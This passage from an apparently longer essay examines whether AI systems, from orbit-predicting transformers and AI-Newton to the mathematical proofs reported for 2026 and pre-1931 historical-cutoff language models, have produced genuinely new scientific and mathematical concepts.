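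### Good predictions without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. The network had 109 million weights. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

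To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers tested its inductive bias by training copies of it on 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In every task, the correct output depended only on the quantities that matter in Newton's theory: masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network had learned to rely on these quantities, the copies should extrapolate in similar ways for solar systems in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

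They also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which according to Newton is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². They then used a modern relative of BACON to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions, running it on five samples that each covered many solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

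The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that no single simple law described the network's predictions. The formulas don't necessarily mean that the network had five theories of gravity, because all the predictions came from the same trained network, and the search returns its best formula even when nothing fits well.

The test supplied enough information to calculate the forces with Newton's law. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the researchers gave the correct force at two points on each test orbit. Only the planet's distance from the sun changes along an orbit, so Newton's law would have given the force at every other point. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the search still returned a wrong law.

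Language models did little better, even though their training data surely included Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model can fail to apply a concept that is in its training data.

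In some cases, the data cannot identify the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object moving in a circle around a fixed centre. Its motion is the same whether the pull weakens with the square of the distance or grows in proportion to it, provided that the two pulls are equally strong at that distance, so even an endless, perfect recording could not distinguish the two laws. Releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be eight times as great under the second law. Vafa and colleagues' data did not have this problem, because they included elliptical orbits. The second law would put the sun at the centre of each ellipse instead of off to one side.

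In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each by an arbitrary symbol. The network never fully learned which intervals were next to each other, so it could not measure distances accurately. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

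They then varied how many past positions the network could use. If the time step Δ*t* is short, the next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(Δ*t*)²,

where **a** is the acceleration caused by gravity. A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out **a**. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The table shows how well a simple linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from the network's activations, where 1 would be perfect.

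| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given more positions made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. This supports Zahavy's point that reducing prediction errors need not lead to a deeper theory. Liu and colleagues obtained Newtonian forces by supplying an important part of Newton's framework, the idea that a planet's next move depends only on its current position and velocity. All their simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the network could calculate acceleration from position alone, without a concept of mass. The researchers found the force in the activations only because they knew to look for it.

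### A program that defines mass and energy

AI-Newton represents its concepts as formulas, which makes them easier to find. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave the system 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping surfaces. It started with positions, times, some geometry, algebra and differentiation. In up to 1,200 attempts at analysis, it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws on average, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

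Some of the definitions are simple, such as velocity, the rate at which position changes. To define mass, AI-Newton hangs a ball from a particular spring and uses the stretch as the ball's mass. It stores this procedure as part of the definition, so it can measure the mass of any ball that appears in another experiment. Like BACON, AI-Newton measures something in one experiment and uses it as a property of the object everywhere else.

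AI-Newton builds the concept of energy in stages. When balls collide elastically, their total *mv*² stays the same, and the program proposes this as a general law. The law fails when there is a spring, because the ball slows down as it stretches the spring. AI-Newton then searches for a simple term that would restore the law and finds the one we call elastic potential energy, which depends on the stretch. It adds gravitational potential energy in the same way. This is a good example of a new abstraction because each extension makes one quantity useful in more experiments.

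AI-Newton started with some physical knowledge, although Fang and colleagues describe it as having none. They had sorted the objects into balls, springs and slopes, provided a special type of definition for properties that belong to an object, and programmed the system to turn conserved quantities into concepts. Still, the order of its discoveries varied a lot between runs, and removing some of the experiments at random didn't prevent the important ones, so the designers had not laid out a single path to the answer.

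In some runs, AI-Newton defined mass twice, first as gravitational mass and then as inertial mass, based on how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. It detected that the two were always equal and kept only one. This is sensible if the aim is a short list of concepts, but Einstein treated the same equality as a clue that gravity and acceleration were related. AI-Newton could not pursue that clue because its laws had to use the space and time coordinates it was given.

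### What AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist added

Newer systems use language models and often work on unsolved problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The system repeats this many times, as in natural selection.

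AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Four-by-four matrices take 49 multiplications (7 × 7) if his method is applied twice. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48, even when the entries are complex numbers. The method was new, but the idea of saving multiplications by doing more additions was Strassen's. Unless someone finds a reusable idea in the new method, it solves an old problem without introducing a new concept.

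People also contribute more than just the evaluator to such results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's users write a problem description and a simple first program. Experts then spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. In doing so, they may well have formed some of the concepts the final solutions depend on.

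Google's Co-Scientist, in which several language-model agents propose and criticise hypotheses, has produced ideas that biologists tested in the laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) gives two examples, one of which is a proposal to use existing drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The hypothesis is useful, but giving a known drug a new purpose is clearly recombination.

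The other example concerned pieces of DNA found in many different species of bacteria. They travel in shells like those of viruses, and biologists wanted to know how they get into such different hosts. Co-Scientist suggested that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues had already confirmed this in unpublished experiments. However, an earlier paper of theirs described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses, so the remaining step was shorter than it first appeared. The hypothesis combined the existing concepts of shells, tails and hosts in a new way.

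Autonomous laboratories could let AI systems test their own hypotheses. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots that researchers are developing to build and run experiments. For example, a robot could run Yuan and Liu's experiment at twice the distance to find out which force law is correct. But that experiment is an obvious choice only after someone has proposed both laws.

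### Is AI repeating the history of physics in reverse?

Shalyt and colleagues argue that human physics moved from prediction to explanation, while AI has moved the other way. Mayan astronomers predicted events in the sky from repeating cycles. Kepler later found equations that described how the planets move, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which such equations follow. AI started with programs like BACON, which produced equations. Its most prominent recent successes, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, predict protein structures and weather extremely well but don't give people a theory.

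This history depends on which systems one counts, and Shalyt and colleagues admit that it describes only the most visible successes. AI-Newton came after AlphaFold and GraphCast, and their list of AI discoveries includes formulas that language models found in 2026 for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. The comparison with Mayan astronomy is also misleading for weather, because using GraphCast doesn't mean that science has lost a theory. The Maya had no law of gravity, but meteorologists already know the equations for moving air and use GraphCast because solving them is slow.

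Their explanation for the trend is more convincing. They argue that researchers build systems to predict well because they are rewarded for it. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows the same effect on a small scale, since the network that fitted ellipses had the lower prediction error.

Shalyt and colleagues also sort discoveries into three categories: solutions and capabilities, equations and laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They find examples of all three from human physicists, but list only a question mark for frameworks from AI. The systems in this section don't provide an example either. BACON, SciNet and AI-Newton recovered concepts from established physics, and AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist worked on problems that people had stated in existing terms. But new frameworks are rare among human physicists too, so a few years without one from AI is weak evidence that AI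 cannot produce them. Shalyt and colleagues consider whether physics itself has become the bottleneck, and propose testing AI in simulated worlds and on past discoveries.

AI may lack the judgement to pick out promising ideas, because physicists rarely write down how they do this and models therefore have little to learn from. But AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions without any human games. It could do this because every game ended in a clear result, whereas a new physical theory may take decades to prove its worth. The lack of a quick way to score a new framework may therefore be the more serious obstacle. Shalyt and colleagues' proposal to connect AI systems to algebra software would partly address this, because the software could reject inconsistent theories.

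They also propose training one model on measurements from many areas of physics. They suggest that having to predict both planetary orbits and the bending of light with the same internal representation might push the model toward general relativity. Vafa and colleagues' results make this doubtful, because their network was trained on ten million solar systems that all obeyed one law and still didn't learn it. SciNet and the network built by Liu and colleagues produced textbook quantities only after researchers restricted how the stored numbers could change or how much of the past the network could use. For physics that nobody understands yet, someone would have to find the right restriction first, and that might be as hard as finding the theory.

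## Do the mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026 contain new concepts?

AI systems get quicker feedback in mathematics than in physics, because a computer can check a proof within hours or days. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program confirms that it does. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved during the previous six months' wave of AI results, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. This count doesn't measure new concepts. A proof can settle a famous question using only old concepts, and a system can reach a concept without proving anything, as AM did with prime numbers, so we have to look for new concepts in the proofs themselves.

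### Proving theorems and building theories

Mathematicians may prove someone else's conjecture using existing tools. They may construct an object with a required property, such as AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices. They may introduce a new abstraction, meaning a definition that others go on to reuse. Or they may build a theory, a connected body of definitions and theorems that changes the questions people ask.

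In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a case from his own career as a mathematician. Garside theory grew out of the study of braids, the ways of twisting strands around one another. Mathematicians use it to break a braid into simple pieces in a standard order, so they can tell whether two braids that look different are the same. Any two braids with the same number of strands can be joined end to end, but in 2006 Bessis generalised the theory's axioms to cover systems in which one step can follow another only if it starts where the other ended.

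With the new definitions, Bessis's main theorem took only a few pages to prove. He writes that the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He later used one of the definitions to prove a classical conjecture about the spaces left after removing the mirrors of a group of reflections. Other mathematicians took up his language in a 700-page book on Garside theory, which organised this reusable concept and many others into a theory. The proof made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were the better work.

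Nobody had listed "find better axioms for Garside theory" as an open problem, so a count of solved problems would have missed his contribution.

### More unit distances than Erdős expected

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart does well. Each point away from the edge has four partners, and every pair involves two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit gives more. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point's partners are then five steps away along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other. That gives 12 partners per point and about 6*n* pairs. If the unit is √1105 steps, each point has 32 partners. Larger grids allow still more partners per point, but the number rises very slowly, and Erdős conjectured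 that no arrangement could do much better.

An OpenAI model refuted the conjecture in May 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, calls the conjecture one of the central open problems of discrete geometry. The refutation builds on the reason the grid works. If we treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, then 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and 13 and 17 split in a similar way. 1105 is the product of these three primes, each of which doubles the number of available directions. The model replaced this number system with larger ones from algebraic number theory, which make the number of pairs grow at least as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than one.

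The economist Sendhil Mullainathan sees a conceptual advance here, made of small new abstractions. This seems fair. The number systems were old, but treating the grid as one of a large family of such systems is an idea people could use on other problems about distances.

Several AI counterexamples to long-standing conjectures followed in July. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, the doctoral student Kirwin Hampshire (2026) describes being distressed by them. djbinder's data don't support the belief, which these results may have encouraged, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar figure of 21%, or 78 results, for the 372 problems that OpenAI addressed in a single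 release on 6 October. In any case, a counterexample can contain a new idea and a proof can be routine, as the refutation of Erdős's conjecture and Bessis's few pages illustrate.

### A strange new code

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network in which every link has a rule that allows only one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, we can find it easily by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from link to link, and starting again with another colour if they clash. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules, and that with enough colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check) to distinguish a network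 where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one where no colouring satisfies more than 1%.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture matters because it implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. For example, one method of splitting a network into two groups always gets at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between them. We now know that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

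Proofs of this kind usually represent each possible answer by a codeword, a long string that makes cheating easy to detect. In the standard "long code", the codeword lists the replies to every yes-or-no question about the answer. If the answer is red, blue or green, there are eight such questions, including "is it red or blue?" and two trivial ones. The codewords for any two colours differ in four of the eight places. A noise test changes a question slightly and checks whether the reply stays the same. The reply usually stays the same in a real codeword, because it depends on a single colour. The drawback of the long code is its length, since 20 possible answers need more than a million questions.

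The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof for many years. On the night of the release, she texted that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was constructed recursively, with each stage built from earlier ones, and was neither the long code nor its shorter successor. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to collect the code's basic properties from different parts of it.

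The code is a promising candidate for a new abstraction, because others could use it to prove that further problems are hard, as they have with the long code. But Moshkovitz suspects that a proof using a more natural code, based on half-spaces, may also exist. If someone finds that proof, researchers might have no further use for the new code. Her messages were also first impressions, written when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

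### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" can all be true together. With *n* variables there are 2*ⁿ* combinations to try, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better algorithms had cut this to about 1.31*ⁿ*, or roughly half a trillion for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that improvements could only make the base smaller, so the time would always grow like some number above one raised to the power *n*.

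In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding algorithms for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. OpenAI published a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

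The simpler proofs are good evidence that the original contained an idea people could extract and put in their own words. They also suggest that the idea was not far from what specialists already knew. Two companies' systems refuted the hypothesis in the same month, which suggests this too. Being near existing knowledge doesn't make the idea less of an invention, as the history of negative numbers illustrates.

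The refutation also removed any reason to ask which algorithms would be the best possible if the hypothesis were true. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, and those results have lost their support. However, "algorithm", "running time" and "3-SAT" still mean what they did before. Because the field kept its basic concepts, giving up this important belief did not change its framework.

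### A substitute for repeated roots

The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that prime numbers are spread out as evenly as if they were chosen by chance. If each number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below one million. There are 78,498, which is 129 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *n* never grows much faster than √*n*, which is 1,000 in this case.

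On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted it (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But nobody could yet explain the argument in full. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

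The general plan is clearer. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In one such proof, Sergei Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If each solution counts as five roots, there can be at most 20 solutions.

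This method is hard to transfer to whole numbers, because we detect repeated roots by taking derivatives and a whole number has no derivative. The new proof imitates the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repeat. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over the primes up to *X* needs a chain of about √*X* lifts.

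*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* identifies a single hard estimate, which these chains help establish, and two well-understood steps from it to the hypothesis. The chains will be an important new abstraction if mathematicians can also use them to replace repeated roots in other problems. Otherwise, the proof may be a recombination of known techniques on an enormous scale.

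Alpöge deserves some of the credit for the idea. He was already combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him.

### Are the ideas new, or only the combinations?

The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further than any person could. With Claude's help, Zador divided mathematics into 35 fields and sorted the steps of five Lean proofs among them. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12 after adjusting for how unevenly its steps were spread. Of the links between its steps, 29% connected different fields, also the highest share among the five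 proofs.

Zador's map supports his claim about breadth but is little evidence of whether the proof contains new concepts. His method assigned each file to an existing field by its name and the names of its results, so a new concept would also have ended up in one of the 35 fields. He also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof may well make such a connection.

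Some proofs are clearer examples of existing ideas applied to new problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Although the concept was his, he called the solutions deeply creative.

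Leech and colleagues found little originality in a proof from the October release that made partial progress toward the Riemann hypothesis. It showed that the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* grows no faster than about *x* to the power 7/8. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release cite and use the theorem, but doing so doesn't require any new concept from its proof.

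Other results suggest that the models can depart from an established approach. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation like *y*² = *x*³ − 2, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To extend this result to fractions, they had looked for equations that pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but had found no suitable ones. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model proved the result for fractions without such equations, though the proof relies on two other new results from the release.

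Matrix multiplication is another case. When the matrices double in size, Strassen's method takes seven times as many steps, while OpenAI's October algorithm takes only about 4.8 times as many, because its running time grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Aaronson says that it works completely differently from earlier record-holders. In November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson was even more surprised by this proof, because he had expected any such limit to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science. The proof of a result expected to be this hard probably contains an idea that specialists lacked, but we can't tell from his surprise what the idea is.

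The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because combining distant ideas can produce a new abstraction. Whether that happened in these proofs depends on what else people can do with the result.

### Does a concept need someone to understand it?

Bessis published his essay in April 2026, before any of these results. It opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis complains that his profession gives no credit for definitions. AI companies could easily repeat this mistake, because they can use a proof checker to reward a model for a valid proof but not for a definition that will help someone in ten years.

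In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) contrasts two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances when someone solves one of the problems that people have recently designated as major. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes and experience. By the checklist standard, 2026 was an extraordinary year. The generative encounter model is closer to the question of new frameworks, but OpenAI's release was a poor test of that kind of progress because OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems that people had already posed. If the system had invented a fruitful definition without solving any of them, the definition would not have counted as a success.

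The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and gain understanding from. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, replies in effect that a proof used to come with an author who understood it, but now can exist without one. He welcomes the Riemann proof as a book that everyone can start to read.

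Calegari's view fits the question of new concepts better, because a concept can be a computational unit as well as a mental one. It could therefore exist in a proof, or in the model that wrote it, before anyone understands it. De Toffoli and Duede's definition concerns what we should call a proof, so it doesn't settle whether the 17 million lines contain new concepts. They are right, though, that mathematicians get less from a proof they can't follow.

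### What later work could settle

The best evidence that these proofs contain new concepts would be later mathematicians, or later AI systems, using their definitions to solve other problems. Lean makes this fairly easy to track, because every definition has a name and a program can list the proofs that depend on it. People will have to understand the definitions before they can use them, and OpenAI's papers can be hard to follow and omit citations. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, have invited mathematicians to rewrite the papers.

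Simplifying the proofs will also help show which concepts are essential. If every shorter proof of the Unique Games Conjecture keeps the strange code, the code is probably essential, and likewise for the chains in the Riemann proof. Where there are two independent proofs, people can compare them now. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a conjecture about the permanent of a table of numbers. The permanent of a two-by-two table is *ad* + *bc*, while the more familiar determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The conjecture says that for large tables the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications to calculate than the determinant. The two proofs give different lower bounds on the number of operations, so they are not copies of each other. An unfamiliar definition that appeared in both would be a strong candidate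 for a concept the problem requires.

Mathematicians may take years to adopt a new definition. The book that used Bessis's definitions appeared nine years after his preprint, so it would mean little if nobody had reused the new code by the end of 2026. AI systems might reuse it much sooner, but someone would have to check that they were using the definition and not just citing the theorem.

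## Can a model trained only on old texts reach a later idea?

Nobody knows yet which definitions in the 2026 proofs other mathematicians will reuse. Researchers can avoid waiting to find out by testing a model on an idea already known to be important, as long as the model has never read about it. A historical-cutoff model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. If it produced an idea that people first had after that date, it would have reached a concept missing from its training data. Several such models now exist, and a developer has tried to get one to produce relativity and quantum theory.

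### The Einstein test

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI benchmarks consist of hard questions with known answers. Wolf had been a straight-A student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks language models are the same kind of good student, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had read. Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know about, to see whether it generates the right questions. He expected models to write exceptionally elegant proofs soon, but said these would not be breakthroughs like Einstein's.

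At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of general intelligence, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Nature*.

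Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld had already named the idea in *The Einstein Test* (2025), and they have since worked out a protocol with two colleagues. The developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system trains on this material and receives a description of the problems scientists faced at the time. It can also request experimental results, which a team of assistants supplies if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. If the system designs a feasible new experiment, the team carries it out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better than it.

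This protocol gives the system more help than Wolf's proposal does, because people choose the problem and the system only has to find the solution. Describing the problem fairly is still difficult. The protocol includes a warning against hints that depend on hindsight, but its own example for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured this effect in 1905, when Einstein derived it from his theory, so a system given this question would already have part of the answer.

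### Separate pulses of light

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried something similar on a small scale. Hla's model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters (weights). Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, after filtering out later material. Modern language models helped tune it to answer questions and graded its answers. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. They also named the assumptions the model should doubt, and one prompt included Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating box.

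Most of the answers were wrong, but a few came close. In one, the model proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's idea of light quanta. In others, it connected gravity with acceleration. Hla thinks the model was probably repeating plausible words without understanding the physics.

The answer about pulses lacks the part of Einstein's idea that explains the experiments. In his account from 1905, light of frequency ν arrives in portions of energy *h*ν, where *h* is a constant, and an electron uses up at least a fixed amount of energy *W* to leave the metal. The fastest electrons therefore escape with energy

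*E* = *h*ν − *W*.

For potassium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts. A portion of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves 0.8 for the electron. A portion of deep red light carries about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons from potassium, however bright it is. These results follow from the idea of separate pulses only if the energy of a pulse depends on its colour.

The wording was also available before 1900. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The model may have recombined existing ideas by applying Stokes's description to ordinary light. The answers about gravity are weaker evidence, because the prompt had already described the physicist in the lift.

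We can roughly count how much information such prompts supply. If physicists in 1900 took 64 things for granted, pointing to the one they should doubt supplies six bits. Picking the best of a thousand answers adds about ten more. This information is hard to get without hindsight, and a scientist may spend years doubting the wrong thing.

A useful control would be to give the model a misleading prompt, such as one that describes the same observations but suggests doubting the conservation of energy. If the model adopted that idea just as readily, its near-hits would only show that it follows suggestions.

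### A model from 1930 tries to program

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a much larger model in *Introducing talkie*. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the date because American copyright on works from 1930 has expired. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

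So far they have reported a programming test, in which they gave a series of models trained on pre-1931 text a standard set of problems in the programming language Python. The prompt included some randomly chosen functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. These models produced only one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, and small variations on the examples, though the results improved slowly with model size. Models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code, did far better.

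In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but schoolbooks before 1931 explained that subtraction undoes addition. The model applied that old concept in a notation that appeared only in its prompt, not in its training data, so this is also recombination.

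Talkie can also write fluently about things it has no concept of. Willison (2026) asked it for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a computer format for images. Talkie replied that "An SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle was generated in 1860" and added that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback on the banks of the Rhine. The error is obvious here, but a reader who knows Einstein's theories could more easily mistake a confident sentence about light or gravity for a discovery.

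Levine and colleagues planned to release a language model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Others include Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which was trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026).

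### How later knowledge gets in

Developers train these models from scratch because asking a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that later knowledge is especially hard to remove when it bears on a question only indirectly, as a cause of something else. Training from scratch does not guarantee that all later knowledge is excluded either.

When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws from 1933 to 1935. It said his presidency ended in 1937, when his first term ended, so its source may have been a text from that term. 张 reports that talkie has also answered questions about the 1950s correctly. According to The Decoder, later text can get into the training data through a new preface in the 1960 edition of a 1925 book, a wrong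 date in a library catalogue, or footnotes that an editor added long after the author died. The developers had trained a classifier to catch such text, but it missed some.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. The model had nevertheless learned some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The paper traces both leaks to a systematic problem with dates. The library's main date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

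This kind of mistake is especially dangerous for a test about physics, because physicists publish in journals. *Annalen der Physik*, where Einstein published his 1905 papers and his 1916 account of general relativity, began in 1799. A catalogue that dated every volume by the first would put Einstein's papers in the 18th century.

Later ideas can also enter a model through tuning. Willison quotes talkie's developers, who used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote listicles, the numbered lists common on websites. This style could hardly have come from pre-1931 text, so it presumably came from the judge. A judge trained on texts about relativity could pass on physics in the same way, by giving slightly higher marks to answers that are closer to Einstein's theory.

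Luo and colleagues tried to keep later knowledge out of the data they used to tune TypewriterLM. Each answer in that data could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. TypewriterLM then learned to write further questions itself.

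### Checking the cutoff

One check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events. If the model gives a text the probability *P*, its surprise per byte (roughly, per letter) is

−log₂ *P* / (number of bytes).

Text about events after a model's cutoff should be more surprising to it, meaning that the model assigns the text a lower probability. Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff for each historical model they plotted, but stayed flat for a modern model. The average surprise can show that a model was trained on little text about later events, but a few leaked pages would barely change that average.

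They also asked each model to explain events and give their dates. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, whether or not it got the year right. The highest leakage rate for TypewriterLM was 0.6%, from a version that gave correct information about only 20.3% of the earlier events.

These rates probably understate leakage, because a model cannot recall everything it has read. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events (0.6 divided by 0.203) would be in its training text. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event may appear only once. It could also be lower, because some correct answers may be guesses based on the question's wording.

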